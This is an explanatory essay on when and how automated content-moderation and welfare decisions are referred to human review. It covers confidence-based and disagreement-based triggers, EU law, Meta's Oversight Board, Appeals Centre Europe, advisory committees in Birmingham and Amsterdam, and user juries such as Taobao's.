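Suppose 60 per cent of a platform's users think that swearing at a politician is harassment and 40 per cent do not. If 101 randomly chosen users rate each such post, the majority will call it harassment about 98 per cent of the time. A well-trained model should therefore predict "harassment" with about 98 per cent confidence, even though two users in five disagree. With only five raters per post, the majority would call it harassment about 68 per cent of the time, so the model's confidence should be much lower. Collecting more ratings makes the majority label more reliable but the model's confidence a worse guide to how divided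 people are.

Yadav tested how well a model's confidence identifies disputed comments. The task was to pick out the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most, and performance was measured by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A commercial model's confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. For example, the model rated "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" 96 per cent likely to be toxic, but only 59 per cent of raters called it toxic.

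Asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or obscene, worked much better. Yadav measured how many of the answers were borderline, and this signal scored 0.75. It cost $0.000025 per comment, so a platform with 10,000 cases a day could check all of them for 25 cents.

The remedy does not work everywhere. It scored 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech collection, where the six questions matched the subject less well. Confidence is sometimes useful. In a smaller comparison, the confidence of specialist toxicity classifiers scored up to 0.77, though the best of them had been trained on the same collection of comments. In some models, low confidence may therefore indicate disagreement, but an operator would have to check this against real ratings before relying on it.

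Yadav also found that the signal that was good at finding disputes was poor at reducing losses. The reason lies in the size of each loss. Leaving up a toxic comment loses 5 units, removing an innocent one loses 1, and asking a person loses 0.5. If q is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, which Yadav treats as the probability that it is toxic, the expected loss is 5q for leaving the comment up and 1 − q for removing it. Asking a person therefore has the smallest expected loss only when q is between 0.1 and 0.5.

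A comment that splits the raters evenly is at the edge of that range, since removing it costs 0.5, the same as asking. Referral saves the most at q = 1/6, where five in six raters see nothing wrong with the comment. A cost-minimising rule would therefore prioritise comments on which most people agree. In Yadav's test, referring comments by the six-question signal saved barely more than referring them at random, while referring them by confidence did noticeably better. Yadav attributes much of that advantage to the model's calibration errors happening to fit the chosen costs, and advises operators with calibrated probabilities to rank cases directly by expected loss.

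Rater disagreement is an imperfect sign of a conflict over values, because raters also make mistakes. Disagreement is common in this field. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a hate-speech dataset with an agreement score of 46 per cent and an emotion dataset with 27 per cent, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates tasks whose answer is visible on the surface from tasks that require people to draw on their own backgrounds and beliefs. Disagreement over a visible fact is probably an error to correct, but when it comes from people's beliefs, it is information to preserve.

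Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to distinguish kinds of disagreement automatically. They gave five copies of one language model different perspectives, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave its reasons, and software measured how similar the reasons were. If the copies give similar reasons but reach different conclusions, they may be weighing the same considerations differently, and the case is a candidate for human judgement. If their reasons also differ, the post may be unclear, and finding out more about it could be more useful than debating it.

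On 1,000 posts, this method scored 0.72 at identifying the quarter on which human raters disagreed most. Counting the copies' split votes scored 0.66, and one copy's stated confidence scored 0.61. If the scores of disputed and undisputed posts followed bell curves of equal width, a platform that used this method to send 200 of 10,000 posts to panels could expect about 140 of them to come from the most disputed quarter. Selecting posts by stated confidence would yield about 90, and selecting them at random would yield 50. Wawer and Chudziak avoid claiming that disagreement among copies of a model is the same as a conflict of human values.

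The difference between the two purposes will matter more as models improve. If a calibrated model is 99 per cent confident and L is €200, the expected loss is €2 for the software and €30 for the panel, so only a v above €28 would justify a referral. If the model's chance of error is below the panel's 5 per cent in every case, the cost rule refers no cases, however high the stakes, even though people may still be as divided over swearing at politicians as before.

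Raising v for every case would not solve this, because the system would still begin with the cases in which the model is least sure. Deliberation for the sake of legitimacy needs a trigger of its own. If d is the predicted level of disagreement, the rule could be

refer if p < 1 − e − c/L, or if d is above a chosen limit

### Disagreement, stakes, chance or request

Choosing cases by predicted disagreement has the clearest connection to the reasons for deliberating, and researchers have simulated a related rule for allocating ambiguous cases on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. But predictions of disagreement depend on who supplied the ratings. If nearly all the raters come from one country, a post that insults a small minority elsewhere may look uncontroversial because nobody from that minority rated it. The operator should at least publish who the raters were.

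A rule based on stakes is easier to explain and doesn't require predicting what users think. For example, it might send every permanent account closure to people, whatever the model's confidence. But people don't always disagree about high-stakes cases. Almost everyone would agree on closing an account that sells stolen bank details, so the only question is whether a particular account did. A rule based on stakes alone would also miss any low-stakes case that raises a principle affecting thousands of later cases.

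Random sampling sends people many easy cases, which is wasteful if the aim is to settle disputes. But it is the only one of these triggers that regularly brings up cases nobody suspected, including wrong decisions that the system made confidently and so never refers. If a panel reviews 100 randomly chosen automatic decisions and would have decided five differently, the platform can estimate that the panel would reverse about 5 per cent of all its automatic decisions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 11 per cent. Random sampling is also harder for users to manipulate than a trigger based on complaints, which they could set off by organising a campaign.

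Reviewing a case when the person affected asks for it takes account of their own view of what is at stake. But this depends on them knowing that software made the decision, understanding how to object and having the time to do it. Himmelreich worries about people who have little time or money to take part, and they may be the least likely to ask. The random sample can help detect this problem. If the panel would reverse as many decisions for one group as for another, but the first group appeals half as often, the appeals process is probably harder for that group to use.

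These triggers select different cases, so a platform with 200 places a day could divide the places among them. It might reserve 20 for random cases and share the rest between disputed posts, serious penalties and appeals. It would have to set the shares in advance, because otherwise a surge of appeals could fill every place.

### What the law already requires

European law selects cases for human review mostly by how much is at stake and whether the person asks for it. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making*, a glossary entry from a compliance firm, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly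 consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Removing one post may not be significant enough to fall under Article 22, but ending someone's livelihood can be. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human review from 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 22 and the duty to inform people how an organisation uses their data. Uber has appealed.

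An organisation cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21) concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. As Baum and Laux note, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. By the same reasoning, a panel that nearly always follows the software's score might not count as the real decision-maker, although the court did not consider panels.

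Regulators intend to examine this kind of reliance in hiring. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. If an employer's recruiters reject candidates with one click, the employer may have to show that the recruiters sometimes have reason to disagree with the software.

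The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change.

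In a later draft, dated 27 May, the Council of the EU (2026) revisited the article. It kept the article worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, and it kept the right to human intervention. An added explanatory passage states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. This would settle an argument about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, largely in companies' favor.

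The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

On online platforms, user complaints can also trigger human review under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to give users at least six months to challenge moderation decisions, free of charge. Users can complain if the platform removed their post or rejected their report. Under Article 20(6), as adopted in 2022, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The original decision can be fully automated, so a person may never review the case if the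 user doesn't complain.

Neither law uses disagreement among the public as a trigger for human review, and neither requires the reviewers to deliberate. One suitably qualified employee of the company can be enough. A user who wants an outside review can take the case to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21.

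## How does it work to refer decisions to an external body?

An external body is a panel, board or tribunal outside the organisation that runs the system. The dispute settlement bodies of Article 21 are one kind. Meta created another to review its own decisions. Some police forces and cities ask outside advisers to judge a piece of software as a whole before officials start using it.

The designers of such a body must decide who sits on it, who picks its cases, who funds it, whether its rulings bind the operator, and whether a ruling settles only one case or also changes the rule for later ones. The designers of these four bodies made very different choices.

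| | Meta's Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe | West Midlands Police ethics committee | Amsterdam's Participation Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 21 experts from around the world | Specialist staff | Outside experts and community members | Benefit recipients and their advocates |
| Who picks the cases | The Board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals | Users, within the Centre's scope | The police, who bring projects for review | The city, which consults on its plans |
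| Who pays | Meta, through a trust | Platforms, through fees | Public funds | Public funds |
| Does it bind? | Rulings on posts do, policy advice does not | No | No | No |
| What does it settle? | One post, with advice on the rule | One dispute | Advice on a whole system | Advice on a whole system |

### From appeal to ruling at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, at a time of public anger over hate speech, privacy and arbitrary removals. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members include law professors and a former prime minister of Denmark. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) outlines the procedure, and the Board's charter and bylaws supply the details of the panel stage:

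1. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post, or to leave one up, first appeals within the company. If that fails, the user can appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of Board members selects a small number of cases, looking for ones that are difficult and matter to many users.
3. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, discusses the case in private. It reads public comments, puts questions to Meta, and asks whether the decision fitted Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments.
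4. The panel looks for consensus and votes if it finds none. A majority of the whole Board must then approve the draft.
5. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post, unless doing so could break the law.
6. The Board can add recommendations about Meta's rules. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly, but it may refuse.

The Board can reach different conclusions at the fifth and sixth steps. In a 2026 case about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event, it upheld Meta's decision on the post but called for an exception to the privacy rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta can also ask for advice on a policy without a case, and the Board answers with a policy advisory opinion.

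This is deliberation in the full sense, since panel members have to give one another reasons before they vote, but it is slow. Although the Board can issue an expedited decision within 30 days, Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a critical assessment of the Board's first five years, found that a ruling sometimes takes most of a year, even on a post that credibly incites political violence.

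Hardly anyone who appeals to the Oversight Board gets a ruling. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Ten times as many panels would still leave more than 99.8 per cent of the appeals without a decision. In *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, an AFP report published by Dawn in December 2025, a critic says that real oversight would have to be far bigger and faster.

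Of those 65 decisions, 31 were "summary" decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after learning that the Board has selected the case. In nearly half of the cases, then, the author or complainant got a different outcome because somebody at Meta looked again before any panel had ruled. This is a benefit of having an external body, but not of deliberation.

Summary decisions also inflate the Board's overturn rate. Social Media Today reported that the Board overturned Meta in around 90 per cent of more than 50 decisions in 2023. That doesn't mean Meta's moderation is usually mistaken, because the Board looks for doubtful cases and counts as overturned some in which Meta had already admitted the error. A random sample of appeals would better show how often Meta gets things wrong.

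The appeals are also unrepresentative of Meta's users. A third came from the United States and Canada, 7 per cent from Central and South Asia, and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board can make up for this when it selects cases. Paolo Carozza, a law professor and one of its co-chairs, told Platformer that its work has been especially valuable in the global South, where cases might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

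### Can a few rulings govern many cases?

The usual reply to the capacity objection is that a supreme court also hears few cases, and does not need to hear every dispute because its rulings guide all lower courts. This argument has some merit for Meta. Five policies, on bullying, nudity, violent threats, hateful conduct and restricted goods, accounted for 81 per cent of the appeals to restore content in 2024, so a clearer rule on any of them could affect many posts.

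The Oversight Board's rulings themselves have little effect on later cases. Under the Board's charter, Meta must apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context where feasible. This excludes the much larger number of posts that are only similar. Carozza told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that individual decisions mean very much, and that a case is useful when the Board links it to a wider problem. If he is right, the Board influences later cases mainly through its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

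One mechanism does let a single decision govern thousands of others. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have found to break its rules, and software removes every copy that anyone posts. If a reviewer adds an item by mistake, the software removes every copy of that too. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank. According to the ruling, 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98 per cent of them had won, yet it stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta has since built a system that detects spikes in successful appeals over a single image, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years.

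Other evidence comes from counts before and after a change of rule:

- Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", next to the name of someone it had listed as dangerous. The word caused more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice in 2024, daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.
- The Board argued that an Iranian protest slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei" was political rhetoric and not a threat. Once Meta allowed it during the protests, Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29 per cent across the same set of pages, groups and accounts.
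- A case about a video of a sexual assault in India led to an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. In three months Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, including some that it would previously have removed.

The third finding is the most convincing because it is a count of posts that the exception covered. The other two figures could partly reflect events during the period studied. The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, when many people probably had reason to write about martyrs. Neither comparison had a control group. Even so, the shaheed opinion very probably affected more posts than the Board could ever review.

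How much of its advice Meta follows is harder to establish than the headline figures suggest. The Board's annual report gives this breakdown of its 317 recommendations, as of August 2025:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published evidence | 47 |
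| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Meta left it out or reframed it | 26 |

The rows add up to 315 recommendations, and the report does not account for the other two. Its summary says that 74 per cent of the recommendations are "implemented, in progress" or work that Meta says it already does. The five-year report later restated this as Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. Published evidence supports full or partial implementation of 107, or 34 per cent.

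Meta also counts generously. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta is implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 80 per cent of recommendations, but exploring feasibility can end in a refusal. A third is still a respectable share for advice that nobody can enforce, and some of the changes were large. Users whose posts Meta removes can now explain the context when they appeal, for example that they quoted a slur to condemn it. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80 per cent of the people appealing added an explanation.

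The comparison with a supreme court also fails because Meta can rewrite its policies whenever it likes, whereas a company that loses in court cannot rewrite the law. In January 2025 Meta permitted some speech that it had previously banned as hateful, and Platformer reports that the announcement surprised the Board. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board responded in April with 17 recommendations. Even the Board's binding rulings are binding only because Meta has promised to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the Board with meaningful reforms and real independence, but points out that technically its rulings bind no one.

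### Depending on the company under review

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust. It can't withdraw money already committed, and Board members serve fixed terms, so Meta can't directly punish a ruling it dislikes. But it can decline to pay more into the trust. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who has studied the Board since its creation, told Platformer that the funding "limits their willingness to push back", partly because members don't want to lose a comfortable income.

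The Board's record is mixed. When Meta announced its new policies in January 2025, the Board publicly welcomed part of them. It published criticism in April, but was largely silent that year about revelations on child safety and fraudulent advertising. None of this proves that money influenced the Board. Members might have kept quiet because they thought of themselves as judges, who do not comment outside their cases. Carozza believes that the comparison with a court has held the Board back.

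The Oversight Board's dependence on Meta became easier to see in 2026. In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028, had already cut the budget significantly, and was referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) reported that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option. In May, the Board announced that it had secured funding through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* added that Meta had renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and answer the Board's questions.

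Neither side disclosed the amount. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a report by the technology site Engadget that the Board had received only half of the 2028 money, which was a smaller sum than before. The same report put Meta's total payments at over $280 million, for more than 200 binding rulings and the policy work. Board members would also like to advise AI companies, which would bring in other income, but Meta has not moved forward with the changes to the Board's legal documents that this would require.

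Meta could keep paying but have less leverage if it committed ten years of funding at once, because it would have far fewer occasions to threaten a cut. The more thorough solution is for the law to decide who pays, as the EU has done.

### Dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act

Users can choose any Article 21 body that covers the platform and the subject. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years, after checking their expertise and their independence from the platforms. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, but the bodies cannot impose a solution.

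If the body decides in the user's favor, the platform has to pay the body's fee. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they acted in bad faith. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Dublin that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, said at its launch in 2024 that it would charge platforms €95 a case. It does not charge users for submitting a dispute.

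This arrangement removes the platform's control over the budget but creates a different incentive. Users choose the body and platforms pay, so a body that often rules for users might attract more business. The law tries to prevent this by forbidding bodies to link their reviewers' pay to the outcome. In the account suspensions it was able to examine, the Centre agreed with the platform about two times in three, which doesn't suggest that it simply sides with users.

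According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), staff check that a dispute falls within the Centre's scope and ask the platform for the post in question. They then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, including exceptions that refer to human rights. The average case took 65 days. This external review does not require reviewers to discuss a case with one another, and they do not ask whether the policy itself is good.

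Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms. About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

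The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of the cases it could review. Including default decisions would raise this to 88 per cent, but the higher figure would mostly measure how often platforms fail to send the material.

Even the 59 per cent depends heavily on who complains. Almost half of the reviewed cases were posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of them. For all other cases, the rate works out at 48 per cent. Three civil society organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases, and they presumably picked posts they thought clearly broke the rules.

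The system works worst for account suspensions, which matter most to many users. People submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied enough material for the Centre to decide fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied enough in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes say that they cannot find the post that led to the ban, or send only the text of the user's profile. The Centre then issues a default decision in the user's favour, but the user may still be locked out.

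Platforms do not consistently report whether they carry out the decisions, so nobody can calculate an overall compliance rate. The partial figures suggest low compliance. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that by the end of August 2025 TikTok had responded in 20 cases it lost and carried out the decision in half of them. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68 per cent of the cases that the three civil society organisations brought, but it knows of only "a handful" in which a platform then acted. Individual users do sometimes benefit. Meta, for example, restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the complaint.

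The Centre makes over 10,000 decisions a year, which largely solves the Oversight Board's problem of capacity, but it has much less power to make companies comply. The Board can count on Meta to obey its rulings but issues only a few dozen a year. That low volume may help explain why Meta agreed to be bound. A company gives up little by promising to obey a body that will rule on 65 posts, but it would think harder before promising to obey thousands of rulings by reviewers it didn't choose.

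The Centre's decisions set no precedents and contain no general comments on policy, but together they can still influence later cases by revealing a pattern. Several hundred decisions about Slovak-language abuse of Roma people, for example, would be evidence that a platform's filters miss a whole category of posts. In March 2026 the European Commission and the national regulators invited the Centre to contribute to their report on systemic risks, and it sent them cases of this kind. The Digital Services Act also lists carrying out the bodies' decisions among the ways a very large platform can reduce such risks. So a regulator might eventually act on a pattern of decisions even though the platform was free to disregard each one. The Centre's report gives no example of this happening yet.

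### Advice on a whole system

Some external bodies avoid the problem of volume by never looking at individual cases. They review the software, ideally before anyone uses it.

In 2019, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up a data ethics committee. Analysts bring their proposals to the committee, which questions them and advises whether a project should go ahead, change or stop. It publishes its papers and minutes, which is unusual in policing.

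In 2020 the committee considered Most Serious Violence, a model intended to predict which people already known to the police would go on to commit violence with a gun or a knife. Wired reported that the developers had found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. They had claimed accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but the figure fell below 20 per cent after they found the error. The committee unanimously advised against continuing, and the police, who had never used the model in operations, stopped developing it in that form.

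The police followed the advice, but they had little reason to keep a model that no longer worked. The case therefore can't show whether they would have dropped an accurate model because the committee thought it unjust. The committee did put the failure on the public record, where journalists found it.

The Amsterdam case is a harder test because the advisers opposed a project that officials still believed in. Smart Check was a model that scored welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine for errors or fraud. The city tried to make it fair by leaving out nationality and gender, paying for outside checks, and consulting the Participation Council, a committee of about 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The Council opposed the model because it feared discrimination.

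The city went ahead with a live trial in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, an early version of the model had wrongly flagged migrants too often, and the developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. In the trial, however, the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the model in late 2023.

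The Council got the result it wanted, but apparently not because of its advice. Officials overrode that advice, then dropped Smart Check when their own trial figures disappointed them. If the trial had gone well, Smart Check might be in use today over the objections of the people it would have scored. Having advisers raise a concern, the city test it, and elected politicians decide is a reasonable way to handle bias, because a trial can measure bias. But a trial can't resolve an objection to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, so an advisory body needs some other protection for objections of that kind.

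A modest protection would be the rule Meta accepted for the Oversight Board's recommendations, which requires the operator to respond publicly within 60 days. A city could commit to publishing its reasons before a trial begins. A stronger version would let officials override the advice only by a vote of the elected council, which would at least make sure the politicians had considered the matter.

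### Platform councils of ordinary users

Most external bodies consist of experts, but expertise doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. Some surveys find that users rate expert panels highly, but this shows only that users perceive them as legitimate. The Participation Council is an exception because it includes people the system would affect. Several scholars and campaigners have proposed similar bodies for social media, called platform councils or social media councils.

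Advocates of platform councils often model them on the German broadcasting council, in which delegates of churches, trade unions, political parties and other groups supervise a public broadcaster. The coalition that took office in Germany in 2021 promised to promote platform councils, but it broke up in 2024 without creating one. Delegates of organised groups are not ordinary users, and somebody has to choose which groups deserve a seat. Another version of the proposal selects members by lot from the platform's users, as in a mini-public.

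Such a council would answer some of the objections to the Oversight Board. Klonick's worry about income would matter less, because a member who serves for six months and then returns to an ordinary job has little to lose by annoying the company. Choosing members by lot also gives users an equal chance of a seat, which appointing experts does not. But new members would know less about moderation than the Board's lawyers do, so they would rely more on briefings. If the company wrote those briefings, it could regain much of the influence it lost by giving up appointments.

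A council of users would be no faster than a council of experts at deciding cases. Five people who need a day to discuss three posts would get through about 750 in a working year of 250 days, while the imaginary platform has 10,000 disputes a day. A council of users makes more sense for questions about the rules, such as whether swearing at a politician counts as harassment. Unlike a citizens' assembly that writes the rules in advance, a standing council could respond to problems that appear once the system is running.

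The council would also need powers that the existing bodies lack. Appeals Centre Europe cannot make platforms hand over the posts it has to judge, and the Oversight Board depends on Meta's cooperation for information. A council that had to ask the company for its evidence would have the same weakness, however representative its members were. The law would have to give it access to the company's data, a budget that the company doesn't control, and at least a right to a reasoned reply.

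## How does it work when users decide the cases themselves?

A user jury is a group drawn from a system's own users that decides individual cases, either by deliberating or by simply voting. The juries that large platforms have built mostly just vote. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, users settled more than 600,000 disputes over purchases between June 2016 and February 2018, half of them in 73 minutes or less. Taobao's jurors could work this fast because they never talked to one another. By comparison, a council of five users might discuss three posts in a day.

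### Voting alone or talking first

In 2020 the researchers Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang built both kinds of jury for an experiment on content moderation. They called them digital juries, by analogy with jury trials in court, and divided the process into five stages:

1. **Jury selection:** the platform decides who can serve and picks the jurors.
2. **Onboarding:** the jurors learn what their task is.
3. **Case trial:** they examine the disputed post.
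4. **Consensus formation:** they turn their separate judgements into one verdict.
5. **Outcome enforcement:** the platform carries out the verdict, or treats it as advice.

The two versions differed at the fourth stage. In the blind-voting version, each juror scored how toxic the post was and recommended an action, without seeing what the others thought. In the deliberating version, the jurors first spent at least four minutes in a chat room. They could keep talking as long as they liked and change their votes freely.

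Fan and Zhang recruited 82 people, who served in groups of six. Participants also saw a "status quo" process for comparison, in which the platform announced its decision and reasons. They rated the juries above the status quo for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, though not for efficacy, and 55 per cent liked the status quo least of the three processes. Those who preferred the status quo tended to value speed and had more trust in paid moderators and algorithms. The deliberating jury scored significantly higher on care than the blind-voting one.

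These ratings come from the jurors, not from the people whose posts they judged. Jurors who have just spent several minutes arguing about a post have good reason to believe the jury took care over it. The post's author sees only the verdict and may be less confident of that.

The participants disagreed about whether, in the last stage, the platform should enforce verdicts or treat them as recommendations. Both positions are reasonable. A jury of six users has no obvious authority over another user, and a different jury might have reached a different verdict. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested this second problem by having the same juries deliberate again under new pseudonyms. But a platform that treats verdicts as advice can ignore the inconvenient ones, as Amsterdam's officials did with inconvenient advice from their Participation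 Council.

A chat-room jury also needs six people online at the same time. The hypothetical platform with 10,000 disputes a day would have to fill 60,000 jury seats daily this way. With blind voting, jurors don't have to be online together, so each can vote when they have time.

### How Taobao's jury settles a dispute

Alibaba, Taobao's parent company, launched its Public Jury in 2012. A former employee who helped design it told Lizhi Liu, in an interview cited in *You Be the Judge*, that the company found many disputes too complex to resolve alone and thought involving users would be fairer. The employee said caseload was not the main reason.

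Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* analysed all 618,329 purchase disputes that Taobao's jury decided from 2016 to 2018. In a typical case, a buyer complains that the goods do not match the seller's description and asks for a refund, which the seller refuses. The buyer can then choose between Taobao's customer service and the jury. The seller has no such choice. Sellers must take part if they want to keep their shops, according to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila.

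On Taobao, software sends the case to volunteers in random batches, which makes it hard for anyone to arrange a friendly jury. Volunteers must have been members for a year, have a good credit record and have passed a qualifying test. They read both sides' evidence with the names removed, then vote for the buyer or the seller without seeing other votes. In most of the cases, the first side to get seven votes won, so a panel had between seven and 13 members. At the beginning and end of the period, a side needed 16 votes to win, so panels had between 16 and 31 members. If the buyer wins, Taobao can take the refund from the disputed payment or from the seller's deposit.

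Taobao forbids jurors to communicate with one another or with the parties. They can attach written comments to their votes, and Liu reports that feedback from jurors led the company to adjust more than 140 of its policies in 2013. Jurors can therefore explain their reasoning to the company, but they cannot discuss the case or persuade one another, and the verdict is simply a tally of their individual votes.

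The system is quick, with a median decision time of 73 minutes, compared with three or four business days for customer service. The median was 40 minutes under the seven-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Larger panels explain only part of that gap, because the median wait for the first vote rose from three minutes to 13 hours, and Taobao changed the number of cases it sent out at about the same time. Once voting had started, the median time to finish was about half an hour for the small panels and three hours for the large ones.

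On Taobao, 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes, but half of them judged three cases or fewer. The most active 1 per cent, some 1,550 people, cast more than 70 per cent of the votes, or about 2,800 each. Every vote counts the same, but with participation this uneven, jurors are far from having the equal influence over decisions that Stone and Mittelstadt have in mind.

### Do buyers side with buyers?

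Sellers often complain that the jury is stacked against them. Most jurors are buyers, and sellers cast only about 15 per cent of the votes, so a panel of nine would typically include one or two sellers. Sellers won about 38 per cent of the cases.

The fact that sellers lose most of the cases doesn't prove bias, since buyers may usually be in the right. An employee quoted by Alizila thought they were, because "there is almost always a reason for a complaint". Kwan and colleagues therefore compared how jurors who were buyers and jurors who were sellers voted on the same case. If the two groups vote differently on identical evidence, group membership is affecting the votes, whoever deserved to win. Jurors who were sellers voted for the seller 4.07 percentage points more often than jurors who were buyers. Since about 40 per cent of all votes went to the seller, they were about 10 per cent more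 likely to vote that way. The comparison cannot show whether the sellers, the buyers or both are biased.

The gap between buyers and sellers was wider in doubtful cases. When the first three votes split two to one, the gap in the next four votes was about a third larger than when the first three agreed.

The gap also widened when jurors felt that their own side was losing unfairly. Taobao shows returning jurors how their last cases ended. Some jurors saw the majority rule against their group more often than they had themselves, and their later votes were more biased. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure added about six percentage points to the gap. Kwan and colleagues take this as a warning that feedback can aggravate bias, but the feedback here is only a tally. A seller who learns only that the majority sided with the buyer may well attribute the result to prejudice. Hearing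 the majority's reasons might have had a different effect, but Taobao's design made this impossible to test.

Experience reduced the gap a great deal. Among jurors with no experience it was about 23 points. At the median level of experience it was just over one point, a fall of about 95 per cent. That median is easy to misread, because it is the median across votes, and a few very active people cast most of the votes. A juror at that level had judged more than 10,000 cases. The fitted relationship is

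gap = 23.37 − 1.86 × ln(1 + experience points)

where ln is the natural logarithm and each purchase dispute earns 10 points. For jurors who earned points in no other way, the formula gives these gaps:

| Cases judged | Gap between sellers and buyers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 13,400 | 1.4 |

So the typical juror, who had judged only a few cases, was still quite partial, though the typical vote was not. This may partly be because biased people give up sooner, but individual jurors also became less partial with experience. Kwan and colleagues suggest that jurors learn the role of a judge, and that reading both sides' evidence exposes them to the other group's point of view. Discussion among buyers and sellers might do the latter much sooner, though this is a guess.

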